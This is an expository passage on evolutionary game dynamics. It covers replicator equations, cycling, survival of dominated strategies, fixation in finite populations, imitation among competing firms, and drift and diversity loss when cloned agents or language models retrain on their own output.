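The log-ratio equation suggests why. If one strategy earns 1 less than another for 20 units of time, the ratio of its share to the other's shrinks by a factor of about 485 million. When the payoffs reverse, it must earn 1 more for another 20 units to restore the original ratio. If the best action keeps changing, each recovery can take longer than the last. In a finite population, a strategy that rare would usually have disappeared.

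A rising potential does not always guarantee even slow convergence. In *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) constructed a smooth potential that a continuous-time member of the same family keeps increasing forever without approaching a point where improvement should stop. That process uses a Euclidean penalty, so it is not the replicator equation. Ordinary potential games with finitely many players and actions do not have this problem because their potentials are polynomials.

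### Cycles

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let r, p and s be the population shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Their payoffs are s − p, r − s and p − r, respectively. The average payoff is zero, so these payoffs are also the shares' proportional growth rates. They add up to zero, so the product rps never changes.

In zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors, the replicator equation keeps the product of the three strategies' shares constant. A population that starts with half Rock and a quarter each of Paper and Scissors has a product of 1/32, so it can never reach the only Nash equilibrium, equal thirds, where the product is 1/27. It goes round a closed loop forever, with each share swinging between about 19 and 50 per cent.

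Only the time averages converge. Over a long stretch of time T, the log-ratio equation gives

(1/T) × [total change in log(x_i / x_j)] = average of f_i − average of f_j.

On a closed loop the logarithm stays bounded, so the left side goes to zero as T grows, and all strategies therefore have the same average payoff. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the average state must be a Nash equilibrium. Two-population zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy behave the same way. The sum of the two relative entropies stays constant, and the populations cycle around the equilibrium.

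An average over the whole loop is of little use to someone who encounters the population at one point in it. When half the population plays Rock, Paper earns 0.25 more than the population average, even though no strategy is ahead in the long-run average. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, point out that guarantees about long-run averages can hold while day-to-day behaviour diverges or becomes chaotic.

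The closed loops also require a win to add exactly as much as a loss subtracts. If a win adds more, paths spiral inwards and the population converges to equal thirds. If a loss subtracts more, paths spiral outwards and pass ever closer to all-Rock, all-Paper and all-Scissors in turn. The population stays longer near each corner than near the one before, and even the time averages fail to converge. Updating in discrete steps can also turn closed loops into outward spirals. With four strategies, simulations of the replicator equation have produced chaos.

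### No rule converges everywhere

A different rule might avoid these failures of the replicator equation, but Milionis and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule without memory converges to the Nash equilibria in every game. Under their strict definition, a rule converges only if its chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria. A state is chain recurrent if the rule can bring the players back to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges.

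The counterexample is a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose Nash equilibria form a six-sided loop. The loop has a hole, but the space of all strategy pairs does not. A continuous rule that drew the whole space into the loop would have to deform the space into the loop without tearing it, which is topologically impossible. Some paths must therefore stay away from the equilibria.

Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria. In a whole family of games, no deterministic rule converges, in a similar sense, to the states with a Nash gap of at most ε. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their proof method covers ε up to about 0.09. Some rules that use randomness do reach approximate equilibria.

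Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain that the 2022 proof for exact equilibria depends on two assumptions. The game must be degenerate, meaning that it relies on exact coincidences among payoffs, and convergence must be uniform along the whole loop. In non-degenerate games, players can always converge by choosing one Nash equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But they would have to find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this in general. The replicator equation, in contrast, needs only the current payoffs.

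Biggar and colleagues therefore use complexity theory instead of topology. They conjecture that if a rule converges to Nash equilibria in all games and each of its steps is easy to compute, then equilibria are easy to compute. The conjecture isn't obvious, since such a rule might need exponentially many steps. They prove a related result, that a rule of this kind with an easily computed Lyapunov function could exist only if the complexity classes PPAD and CLS are the same. They leave the general conjecture open and give reasons to think standard proof methods will not settle it.

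Memory does not make every equilibrium attract nearby paths either. Abdelraouf and colleagues consider replicator dynamics in which agents respond to a processed history of payoffs as well as to the running total. They show that no stable linear filter of this kind can make certain isolated mixed equilibria attract nearby paths, such as the three-quarters mix in the Stag Hunt. They also find a modified rule that is locally stable in any game with smooth payoffs, provided it is allowed to settle near an equilibrium instead of exactly on it.

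### Sets of strategies that attract

A population that never settles on a point may still end up using only some of its strategies. Researchers identify these strategies by drawing a preference graph, in which each node is a combination of pure strategies, one for each player. An arrow runs from one combination to another if a single player can make the change without lowering their own payoff. In the Hawk-Dove game between owners and intruders, arrows lead from Hawk-Hawk and Dove-Dove to Hawk-Dove and Dove-Hawk, and no arrow leaves those two. In Matching Pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the four arrows form a cycle.

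A set of combinations is closed under better replies if no arrow leads out of it. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) proved in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* that the pure combinations inside any asymptotically stable set must be closed under better replies. Their results cover the continuous-time versions of the algorithms described above, including the replicator equation for games with roles. If the arrows lead from every combination to every other, as in Matching Pennies, no region smaller than the whole space is asymptotically stable.

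The converse holds when the set consists of all combinations of a restricted list of actions for each player. Such a set attracts nearby paths exactly when it is closed, and a strict equilibrium is the special case with one action per player. For other sets, the graph alone does not determine whether nearby paths are attracted. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a three-player game with a closed set from which nearby paths drift away. The graph's arrows record only which of two payoffs is higher, but the outcome also depends on the size of the difference. Abbadi and colleagues give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees attraction, but there is not yet a complete account of which sets attract.

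### How dominated strategies survive

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more in every population state. Under the replicator equation, it dies out when the better strategy is present, because the log of the ratio of its share to the better strategy's share keeps falling. The same happens under every rule that gives strategies with higher payoffs higher growth rates. It seems that any payoff-based copying should at least eliminate strictly dominated strategies.

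Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, showed that it isn't. They divide copying into two steps: the agent first finds someone to copy, then decides whether to do so. Standard rules assume that the first step picks each strategy in proportion to its share. But an agent that meets someone with its own strategy learns little and might reasonably look again. If it looks up to m times, an i-player considers strategy j with probability

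x_j (1 + x_i + … + x_i^(m−1))

instead of x_j. Users of common strategies look again more often and so consider switching more often, which favours rare strategies. Another rule with this effect is to list the strategies one has met and choose from the list at random, ignoring how many agents used each. Following the majority of those one has met favours common strategies instead. A developer who removes duplicates from a set of recordings may introduce a bias much like that of the listing rule.

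The effect is easiest to see when agents adopt a strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff, without comparing that payoff with their own. Suppose strategy A always has a payoff of 3 and strategy B a payoff of 2, their population shares are a and b, and agents look up to twice. The flow from A to B is proportional to ab(1 + a) × 2, and the flow from B to A to ab(1 + b) × 3. These flows are equal at b = 0.2, so a fifth of the population keeps using the worse strategy. In general, if agents look up to m times, B survives when its payoff is more than 1/m of A's.

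Dominated strategies can survive even when agents compare payoffs and switch only to something better, a case Mertikopoulos and Viossat also consider. If such a population starts with every strategy present and eventually settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium with no dominated strategies left. A dominated strategy can therefore survive only if the population keeps cycling.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat start from a three-strategy game that cycles much like Rock-Paper-Scissors, and add a twin of the third strategy that always earns the same payoff. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the twins would never change. If the dynamics instead favour rare strategies, the twins' shares become equal. They then slightly lower one twin's payoff in every state, so that the other strictly dominates it.

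Some users of the weaker twin now switch to the stronger one, and nobody switches the other way. But the cycle keeps returning to phases in which both twins earn more than some other strategy, and users of that strategy then copy either twin. In other phases both twins do badly, and under the look-again rule users of the more common twin leave at a higher rate. If the payoff penalty is small enough, these gains make up for the weaker twin's steady loss of users to the stronger one.

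In suitable games with small enough penalties, the dominated strategy can keep close to half the population when rare strategies have an advantage, and almost all of it when common strategies have an advantage and it starts out ahead. The proof requires a purpose-built game with nonlinear payoffs, but dominated strategies also survived in simulations of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a weaker copy of Scissors added. In another simulation, agents faced an opponent that alternated between two actions, and payoffs ranged from about 0 to 1. The dominated strategy kept an average share of around 20 per cent with a penalty of 0.05, and around 10 per cent with a penalty of 0.1.

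Mertikopoulos and Viossat explain why the classical result is fragile. Dominated strategies disappear in every game only if strategies with equal payoffs grow at exactly equal rates, and a small bias in whom agents consider copying is enough to make those rates differ.

The guarantees below are for large, well-mixed populations in continuous time.

| Class of game | What happens | What the copying process must do |
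|---|---|---|
| Any game | Strict equilibria attract nearby paths; a path can converge only to a Nash equilibrium | Let better-paid strategies grow faster; start with every strategy present for the second result |
| Games with an evolutionarily stable strategy | Nearby paths converge to it; if it uses every strategy, so do all paths that start with every strategy present | Make growth rates linear in payoffs |
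| Strictly contractive games | Paths converge to the only equilibrium | Make growth rates linear in payoffs; start with all the strategies it uses |
| Potential games | Paths converge to the Nash equilibria of the game limited to the starting strategies, perhaps very slowly | Send the net flow between any two strategies to the better-paid one |
| Zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy | Paths cycle; time averages converge to an equilibrium | Make growth rates linear in payoffs; start with every strategy present |
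| Games with a strictly dominated strategy | The dominated strategy dies out | Rank growth rates by payoff, with no bias towards rare or common strategies; start with the better strategy present |
| Games with roles and a restricted list of actions for each role that is closed under better replies | Nearby paths approach the restricted game | Follow the replicator equation or a related learning rule |
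| All games | No guarantee of convergence | No deterministic rule without memory is enough, under the strict definition |

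## Small populations and relative payoffs

The guarantees in that table apply to populations so large that chance averages out, but a developer may run only 10 or 100 agents. In a population of 10, one agent switching strategies changes a strategy's share by ten percentage points. A strategy with an above-average payoff can die out by chance, and one agent's choice noticeably changes the others' payoffs.

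### How long the equation stays accurate

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, compare random switching in a finite population with the equation that describes its average motion. One agent revises at a time, and N agents make N revisions per unit of time, so each agent revises about once per unit. Let D be the largest gap, at any moment up to time T, between an actual share and the share that the equation predicts. For any tolerance ε and large enough N,

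Pr(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2m e^(−ε²cN),

where m is the number of strategies minus one if there is a single population. For a fixed stretch of time, the probability of straying from the predicted path therefore goes to zero exponentially as N grows.

The constant c does not depend on N, but it shrinks exponentially as T grows, which makes the bound very weak in practice. For Hawk-Dove under pairwise proportional imitation with k = 1, five units of time and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is at least one, and so rules nothing out, unless N exceeds 100 million. Actual populations stay much closer to the equation than the bound guarantees, as the 500 simulated bees did. The theorem explains why large populations follow the equation, but it can't be used to determine whether 100 agents are enough.

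Benaïm and Weibull's second result concerns attractors, which are states or sets of states that all nearby paths approach. If the predicted path leads into an attractor's neighbourhood, the probability that the population also gets there approaches one exponentially in N. The population then stays there for a time that grows exponentially in N. The result does not apply to the closed loops of zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors, because they are not attractors. Chance can move the population from one loop to another until it loses a strategy.

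### The order of limits

An exponentially long time is still finite, and agents that only imitate others never revive a lost strategy. Suppose also that any strategy used by some but not all agents has a chance of losing a user. Benaïm and Weibull show that the population then eventually reaches fixation, where every agent uses the same strategy, with probability one, whatever the replicator equation predicts.

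Where a population ends up therefore depends on the order of two limits, population size N and time. If N goes to infinity first, a Hawk-Dove population stays at half Hawks forever. If N is fixed and time goes to infinity, the population ends up all Hawks or all Doves. The convergence theorems for the replicator equation all take N to infinity first.

Population size determines whether fixation matters in practice. Suppose agents follow the Fermi rule with β = 1 and compare the average payoffs they earn against all the others. Ten agents who start with five Hawks reach fixation after about 31 units of time on average, and there is an 83 per cent probability that they all become Hawks, earning 1 each. A hundred agents who start near the equilibrium take about 40 billion units on average, which is over a thousand years if each agent revises once a second. The review *Stochastic evolutionary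 game dynamics* (2008) notes that for games like this one, the time to fixation also grows exponentially with the strength of selection.

Some copying rules avoid fixation. In *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift in stochastic evolutionary games*, Galla (2018) studies agents who compare average payoffs and copy only those who earn more. In Hawk-Dove with 100 such agents, the two strategies earn exactly the same when there are 51 Hawks, so everyone stops switching. With an odd number of agents there is no exact tie, and the population alternates forever between two neighbouring states. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where a loss subtracts less than a win adds, Galla's simulated populations usually stopped changing when each strategy was played by a third of the agents, and the chance of ending with a single strategy fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the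 population size. But this depends on agents knowing average payoffs exactly. If they compare the results of single games, some agents will always see a luckier one to copy.

### The chance of taking over

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, give a formula for the probability of fixation under the Fermi rule that holds at any strength of selection. Suppose that j agents use strategy A and the rest use B, and let φ_j be the probability that A eventually takes over. In each step, j rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. Let α_j be the probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise. Under the Fermi rule this ratio is simply

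α_j = e^(−β(f_A − f_B)),

with both payoffs calculated for j users of A. The probability of taking over now must equal its expected value after the next step, which gives

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = α_j (φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Each increment is the previous one multiplied by α_j. Since φ_0 is zero and φ_N is one, adding up the increments gives

φ_k = (1 + α_1 + α_1α_2 + … + α_1⋯α_(k−1)) / (1 + α_1 + α_1α_2 + … + α_1⋯α_(N−1)).

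In the Stag Hunt with ten agents, each agent plays all nine others and compares average payoffs. When j agents hunt stag, a stag hunter earns 4(j − 1)/9 and a hare hunter earns 3. A lone stag hunter earns nothing, so at β = 0.1 the first ratio is α_1 = e^0.3, or about 1.35. The denominator is 24.2 and the numerator for k = 1 is 1, so a single stag hunter has about a 4 per cent chance of taking over. With no selection, every ratio is 1, the denominator is 10 and the probability is 10 per cent. Under the replicator equation the probability is zero, because a population with 10 per cent stag hunters always moves towards all hare.

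Stronger selection brings the result closer to the equation. At β = 1, the probability falls to about one in 400,000. Comparisons between studies need care because Traulsen and colleagues add up an agent's payoffs over all its games instead of averaging them. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying all payoffs by a number has the same effect under the Fermi rule as multiplying β by that number. With ten agents, summing makes payoffs nine times as large as averaging does, and the 4 per cent becomes less than one in 100,000.

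In the other direction, a single hare hunter among nine stag hunters takes over with a probability of about 12 per cent at β = 0.1, compared with 10 per cent with no selection. This happens even though all-stag is a strict equilibrium and the hare hunter at first earns less than the others. Stag hunters earn more only while at least eight of the ten agents hunt stag, so two more chance switches to hare remove their advantage. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) shows that, in a large population under weak selection, a single user of one of two strict equilibrium strategies takes over with a probability above 1/N if its strategy becomes the better one at a share of less than a third. That share is a quarter for hare hunting and three quarters for stag hunting, so only hare hunting meets the condition.

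The same formula shows that larger populations follow the replicator equation more closely. The equation predicts that a population starting with 80 per cent stag hunters will end up all stag. At β = 1, the probability of that outcome is 61 per cent with 10 agents, 83 per cent with 100 and 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

### Rare mutations

Fixation is permanent only if there are no mutations. A mutation is any change that turns a copied strategy into a different one, whether by deliberate experiment or by copying error. If mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arises, the population spends almost all its time with everyone using the same strategy and occasionally switches from one shared strategy to another.

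In the Stag Hunt with ten agents and β = 0.1, a jump from all-stag to all-hare is three times as likely as a jump back, with probabilities of 12 and 4 per cent. If both mutations are equally common, the population spends three quarters of its time hunting hare. In general, the ratio of the two probabilities is e^(β(N+1)), so with 100 agents and the same β it is about 24,000 to one. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the mutation rate goes to zero. In larger populations, rare mutation favours hare hunting more strongly, although everyone would earn more by hunting stag.

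The order of limits matters too. In Hawk-Dove with β = 1, a population with vanishingly rare mutation spends about 88 per cent of its time with all Hawks and the rest with all Doves. This holds for any N, but with 100 agents it requires mutations to occur less than once every 40 billion units of time. Benaïm and Weibull instead keep the mutation rate fixed and let the population grow. If one attractor is harder to leave than to reach from everywhere else, a large enough population spends almost all its time near it, and that attractor may well be a mixture. For 100 agents with any realistic mutation rate, this second limit is the better guide to Hawk-Dove.

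### Copying a rival who earns more

An agent can get ahead of another by earning more or by making the other earn less, and imitators who compare payoffs cannot tell which happened. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. In the Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium in this kind of game, each firm produces 4 units. The table shows what happens if one firm then raises its output and the other copies whichever firm earned more.

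| First firm's output | Second firm's output | Profit per unit | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | −7 | −6 |

Moving from 4 to 5 lowers the first firm's profit from 16 to 15, but it lowers the rival's profit to 12, so the rival copies the move. Both firms receive the same price, so the one that sells more earns more as long as the price is above the cost. The process stops when both produce 6 and earn nothing. A firm that goes on to 7 loses more than its rival, and one that goes back to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so the rival copies neither move.

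Vega-Redondo (1996), published in *Econometrica* as *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), proved this for any given number of identical firms that tend to copy successful competitors and occasionally experiment. As experiments become rare, the only long-run outcome is that all firms produce the Walrasian output, at which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. This outcome benefits customers. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games, including some in which players draw on a common resource or spend effort competing for a prize.

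Schlag's argument for proportional imitation assumed fixed payoff distributions, so it does not help in such games. In *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, Ania (2000) considers agents who all play one game and see everyone's actions and payoffs. Ania looks for a rule that, in every game, never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who follows it while the others keep their actions. Only trivial rules qualify, such as never switching, or switching only after earning the lowest possible payoff. Under any other rule, an agent earning more than the lowest payoff sometimes switches, and in some game the resulting combination of actions gives that agent the lowest payoff.

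Whether the effect fades as N grows depends on how far one agent's choice affects the agents it is compared with. Suppose that N firms meet in pairs, every firm plays every other, and firms compare average profits across the whole population. If one firm moves from 4 to 5, it earns 15 on average. The others earn 12 against it but 16 against each other, an average of 16 − 4/(N − 1). The move to 5 looks successful with up to four firms, ties with five and looks bad with six or more. Smaller increases can still succeed, so copying favours an output slightly above the Cournot level:

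q = 12 / (3 − 1/(N − 1)).

This gives 6 for two firms, 4.15 for ten and 4.01 for a hundred. If the hundred firms formed 50 pairs and copied only within their pair, every pair would end up at 6. The effect fades when the comparison group is much larger than the group whose payoffs one agent can change.

When all N firms sell in the same market, imitation leads to the Walrasian output for any N. The Cournot equilibrium approaches this output as N grows, because a firm with many competitors has little influence on the price. With the same demand and costs, profit per unit at the Cournot equilibrium is 12/(N + 1), or 4 for two firms and about 0.12 for a hundred. Adding firms therefore narrows the gap between imitation and Nash equilibrium by lowering equilibrium profits, without raising the imitators' profits.

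Vega-Redondo's result depends on what firms remember. In the example, a firm that also remembered the previous period would see that an output of 4 had earned 16, the highest profit on record, and go back to it. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, shows that with at least one period of memory, the long-run outcomes include every output between the Cournot and Walrasian levels. Training data that pool several generations of recordings, as in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, provide this kind of memory.

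The result also depends on the firms being identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that it fails if costs differ even slightly. A firm with slightly lower costs can move a little away from the Walrasian output and still earn more than its rival, which then copies the move. In theory, every state in which all firms produce the same amount then recurs in the long run. In their laboratory experiments, however, the Walrasian output remained a good predictor of what people did. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that experimental subjects in such markets are attracted to imitation at first but later learn to move away from it.

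### Copying the highest earner in a large population

The imitate-the-best rule also fails the linearity condition, and in small populations it can keep the shares fluctuating forever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, determined how these fluctuations change as N grows. Their model has two strategies, A and B, and several types of agent with different payoff functions. One randomly chosen agent at a time switches to the strategy of the highest earner in the whole population.

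If x is the share of A-players, it grows at the rate 1 − x while the top earner plays A and shrinks at the rate x while the top earner plays B. The rate jumps whenever the top earner's strategy changes, so no ordinary differential equation describes the limit. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi instead use a differential inclusion, which allows a range of rates when the highest-earning A-player and B-player earn the same. They prove that every path of this limiting process converges to an equilibrium, under mild conditions on the payoffs, and that the fluctuations in x shrink to zero as N goes to infinity. In simulations with six types and 40 to 320 agents, and with ten types and 131 to 1,048 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest values of x late in a run narrowed as the population grew.

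These equilibria need not be Nash equilibria, because agents copy others whose payoff functions may differ from their own. In Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's six-type example, one stable equilibrium has 50.9 per cent of each type playing A. At that point, agents of the first type would earn about 1.49 from A and 0.69 from B, so those playing B could more than double their payoff by switching. Nearly half of the first type still plays B, because agents of the fourth type earn 1.49 from it and the first type copies them.

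### Noisy payoffs

Large populations remove the randomness that comes from individual luck, but not shocks that hit every user of a strategy at once, such as a change in the mix of tasks that favours one strategy for a day. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, add persistent shocks of this kind to the learning algorithms that track each action's total payoff. For the member of the family that follows the replicator equation, the log-ratio equation gains a noise term:

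d log(x_i / x_j) = (f_i − f_j) dt + noise.

Their players each learn their own policy, as in games with roles, where mixed equilibria do not attract all nearby paths even without noise. Near such an equilibrium the payoff differences are small, so the noise moves the log-ratio much like a random walk. A random walk eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting point, and when the log-ratio is far from zero, one of the two actions has almost disappeared.

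Cauvin and colleagues prove that in any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. If play converges, its limit must be a pure Nash equilibrium, and the points that reliably attract nearby paths are exactly the strict equilibria. Play therefore never converges in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as Matching Pennies. In that game, the expected sum of the two players' relative entropies is constant without noise but grows without limit with it.

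This makes mixed equilibria poor predictions for agents that learn separately from noisy payoffs, although weak noise may take a very long time to have its effect. The theorem does not cover a single Hawk-Dove population, where payoffs keep pushing the share of Hawks back towards one half.

Nor does the reassuring part, that only Nash equilibria can be limits, extend to copying. Cauvin and colleagues compare their model with one of pairwise imitation, in which the noise acts on the shares themselves. Suppose that strategy A earns a more than B on average and that the noise in the difference has variance σ² per unit of time. While A is rare, the logarithm of its share grows under imitation at an average rate of

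a − σ²/2

instead of a. The reduction arises because gains and losses multiply: a share that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75 per cent of its starting value. For defectors in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a is 1. With σ = 2, the logarithm of a small share of defectors nevertheless falls at an average rate of 1, so a few defectors in a population of cooperators will probably die out. With enough noise, every pure strategy becomes stable in this way in every game, including strategies that are strictly dominated.

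## What plain cloning does to a population

Chance interferes with selection in small populations, but plain cloning removes selection, because payoffs affect neither which recordings enter the data nor how much each one counts. If the learner is an exact table of frequencies, the population changes only by chance.

### Drift without selection

Suppose that a share x of the moves in a Hawk-Dove population are Hawk. A developer records M moves at random, fits a new policy to them and replaces every agent with a copy of that policy. The new agents play Hawk with probability K/M, where K is the number of Hawk moves recorded. K has a binomial distribution, so the next share of Hawks has mean x and variance

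x(1 − x)/M.

Neither expression includes payoffs. If 20 per cent of the population are Hawks and M = 100, the expected next share is 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Both figures would be the same if Hawks earned ten times as much or nothing. Under the replicator equation, the share of Hawks would instead rise towards one half.

Plain cloning follows what biologists call the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before and no variant is favoured. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that a model of single-word frequencies follows exactly this process when it retrains on its own unfiltered output. If new text replaces only a fraction α of the old, the variance of the random change in each generation is α² times what it would be under full replacement.

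A common measure of diversity is the probability that two moves drawn at random differ, H = 1 − Σ x_i². Two moves drawn from the new policy come from the same one of the M recorded moves with probability 1/M, in which case they are identical. Otherwise, they come from two independent draws from the old policy, which differ with probability H. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation. With M = 100, it halves in about 69 generations.

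Eventually every agent plays the same strategy. The expected share of Hawks stays at 20 per cent throughout, and the final share can only be 0 or 1, so the population ends up all Hawks with probability 0.2 and all Doves with probability 0.8. With M = 100 this takes about 100 generations on average, by a standard approximation. The hundred Hawk-Dove agents who followed the Fermi rule in the previous section took about 40 billion units of time, because their payoffs kept pushing them back towards an even mix.

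A population can do better without selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators ends in universal defection under the replicator equation, but under plain cloning it reaches universal cooperation with probability 0.99.

M is the number of independent recordings, which may be far larger than the number of agents. With a million independent recordings, diversity takes about 693,000 generations to halve, so the share of a common strategy hardly changes. A rare strategy can still disappear. If its share is x, it is missing from the recordings with probability (1 − x)^M, which is 37 per cent for a one-in-a-million strategy and a million recordings, and it never returns if the clones are exact tables. But moves by the same agent are often not independent. Suppose each of ten agents plays one pure strategy for life, and each new agent is a clone of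 one randomly chosen predecessor. The population then drifts as if M were 10, however long the recordings are.

The loss of diversity also depends on replacing old recordings with the same number of new ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes retraining as a random walk whose step size depends on the number of samples, M. If M starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the steps shrink so fast that the total expected loss of diversity is only about 2 per cent.

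With unlimited data the drift disappears as well, and every population state becomes a rest point. A population with 20 per cent Hawks stays that way, although Hawks earn 3.4 and Doves 2.8. So plain cloning lacks even the folk theorem's guarantee that a path starting with every strategy present can converge only to a Nash equilibrium.

### Models retrained on their own output

Researchers have studied this kind of loop mainly in single models that generate text or images, where the loss of quality and variety is called "model collapse". Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, first simulated an exact copier and found that its diversity followed the Wright-Fisher formula to within 0.5 per cent. Trained networks behaved like the same process with an added bias. Two sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost diversity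 more slowly than drift alone predicts. An image generator was biased towards its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Over 15 generations of training on its own handwritten digits, its output fell from 30 kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke widths) to one.

When Gilestro made about 10 per cent of each generation's data real digits, all 30 kinds survived. In the exact model, adding m real samples per generation keeps diversity at roughly 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data, as long as real samples are a small minority. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 per cent, however large the rest of the dataset is. A developer could similarly add recordings of human players to a game population. This would stop any one strategy from taking over, but it would also hold the population near the humans' mix of strategies, which may be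 far from an equilibrium.

A language model can come to use fewer different words but use them more evenly. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24 per cent fewer different words than the first. But the probability that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by almost half, because the most common words made up a smaller share of the text. Drift can explain the lost words, but it should make the use of the remaining words less even.

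The direction of change depended on the sampling temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. All of Srivastava's measures of diversity fell at a temperature of 0.7 and rose at 1.25. Temperature would have a similar effect in a game. With exact tables and unlimited data, a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio of Hawks to Doves each generation, so 20 per cent Hawks become 5.9 per cent and then 0.4 per cent. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, so the share of Hawks rises to 33 per cent, then 41, and continues towards 50. This matches the Nash equilibrium of Hawk-Dove only by coincidence, since the same temperature would take a Prisoner's Dilemma population towards half cooperators.

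Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied populations of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among the models, pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it up again and retrained the models on it, for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted human-written text. The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, while the population of 16 started worst and improved. The population of four had the best average over all ten rounds.

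Splitting up exact tables in this way would achieve almost nothing, because the pool would have nearly the same composition. The benefit probably comes from neural networks making different errors that partly cancel, as Hodel and West hypothesised. Their main experiment also does not test pure drift, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random and so favours whatever is already common.

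### One demonstrator or a pool

The replicator equation assumes that agents copy whole strategies, but a clone trained on pooled recordings can mix the moves of different demonstrators within a single game.

Suppose agents play a game for ten rounds, and half of them cooperate in every round while the other half defect in every round. Half of all recorded moves are then cooperation, so a memoryless clone, which cannot see earlier rounds, cooperates with probability one half in each round. It cooperates in all ten rounds in one game out of 1,024 on average, whereas half the demonstrators always do. Nearly all of its runs mix cooperation and defection, which no demonstrator did.

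This can make the clone earn less than every agent it learned from. One example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier and an opponent that cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds against this opponent, an always-cooperator earns 20 and an always-defector earns 12. The clone usually defects within the first two rounds, then keeps cooperating half the time while the opponent defects every round, so it earns about 9.

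With enough data, the pooled clone's policy has a simple form. If demonstrator k supplies a share α_k of the recorded runs, follows policy π_k and visits state s on average d_k(s) times per run, then

π̂(a | s) = Σ_k α_k d_k(s) π_k(a | s) / Σ_k α_k d_k(s).

In each state, the clone averages the demonstrators' policies, giving more weight to those who visit that state more often. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A demonstrator starts somewhere on a line of 1,000 positions, picks left or right at random and keeps going until it reaches an end, which always takes fewer than 1,000 steps. Near the right-hand end, most recorded moves come from runs heading right, so the clone usually moves right there. Near the middle, both directions are about equally common, so the clone wanders back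 and forth. It reaches an end within 1,000 steps only about 86 per cent of the time.

A mixture of memoryless policies is not generally memoryless. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) defines a mixture as drawing one policy at the start and using it throughout. Earlier moves then help to predict later ones even when the state is known, because they are evidence of which policy was drawn. A memoryless clone can't use that evidence. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a clone that knows the step number could match how often each action occurs in each state, but not the distribution of whole runs. In the ten-round example, the round number wouldn't help, because half the agents cooperate in every round.

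The opposite conversion is always possible in a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that any memoryless policy in such a problem is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies, one of which is drawn at the start. The coin-flipping clone is equivalent to an even mixture of all 1,024 sequences of ten moves. The original population used only two of them, and the replicator equation could never have introduced the other 1,022.

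A clone that sees its own history can reproduce the original mixture, although this does not restore selection. It cooperates in the first round with probability one half, then repeats whichever move it made first, as the agents in the recorded runs did. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that data from a mixture of policies can require including the full history in the state, and that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, make this feasible. However, each clone draws a new strategy for every game, whereas each original agent kept the same one for life, so an opponent who met the same agent twice could tell the difference.

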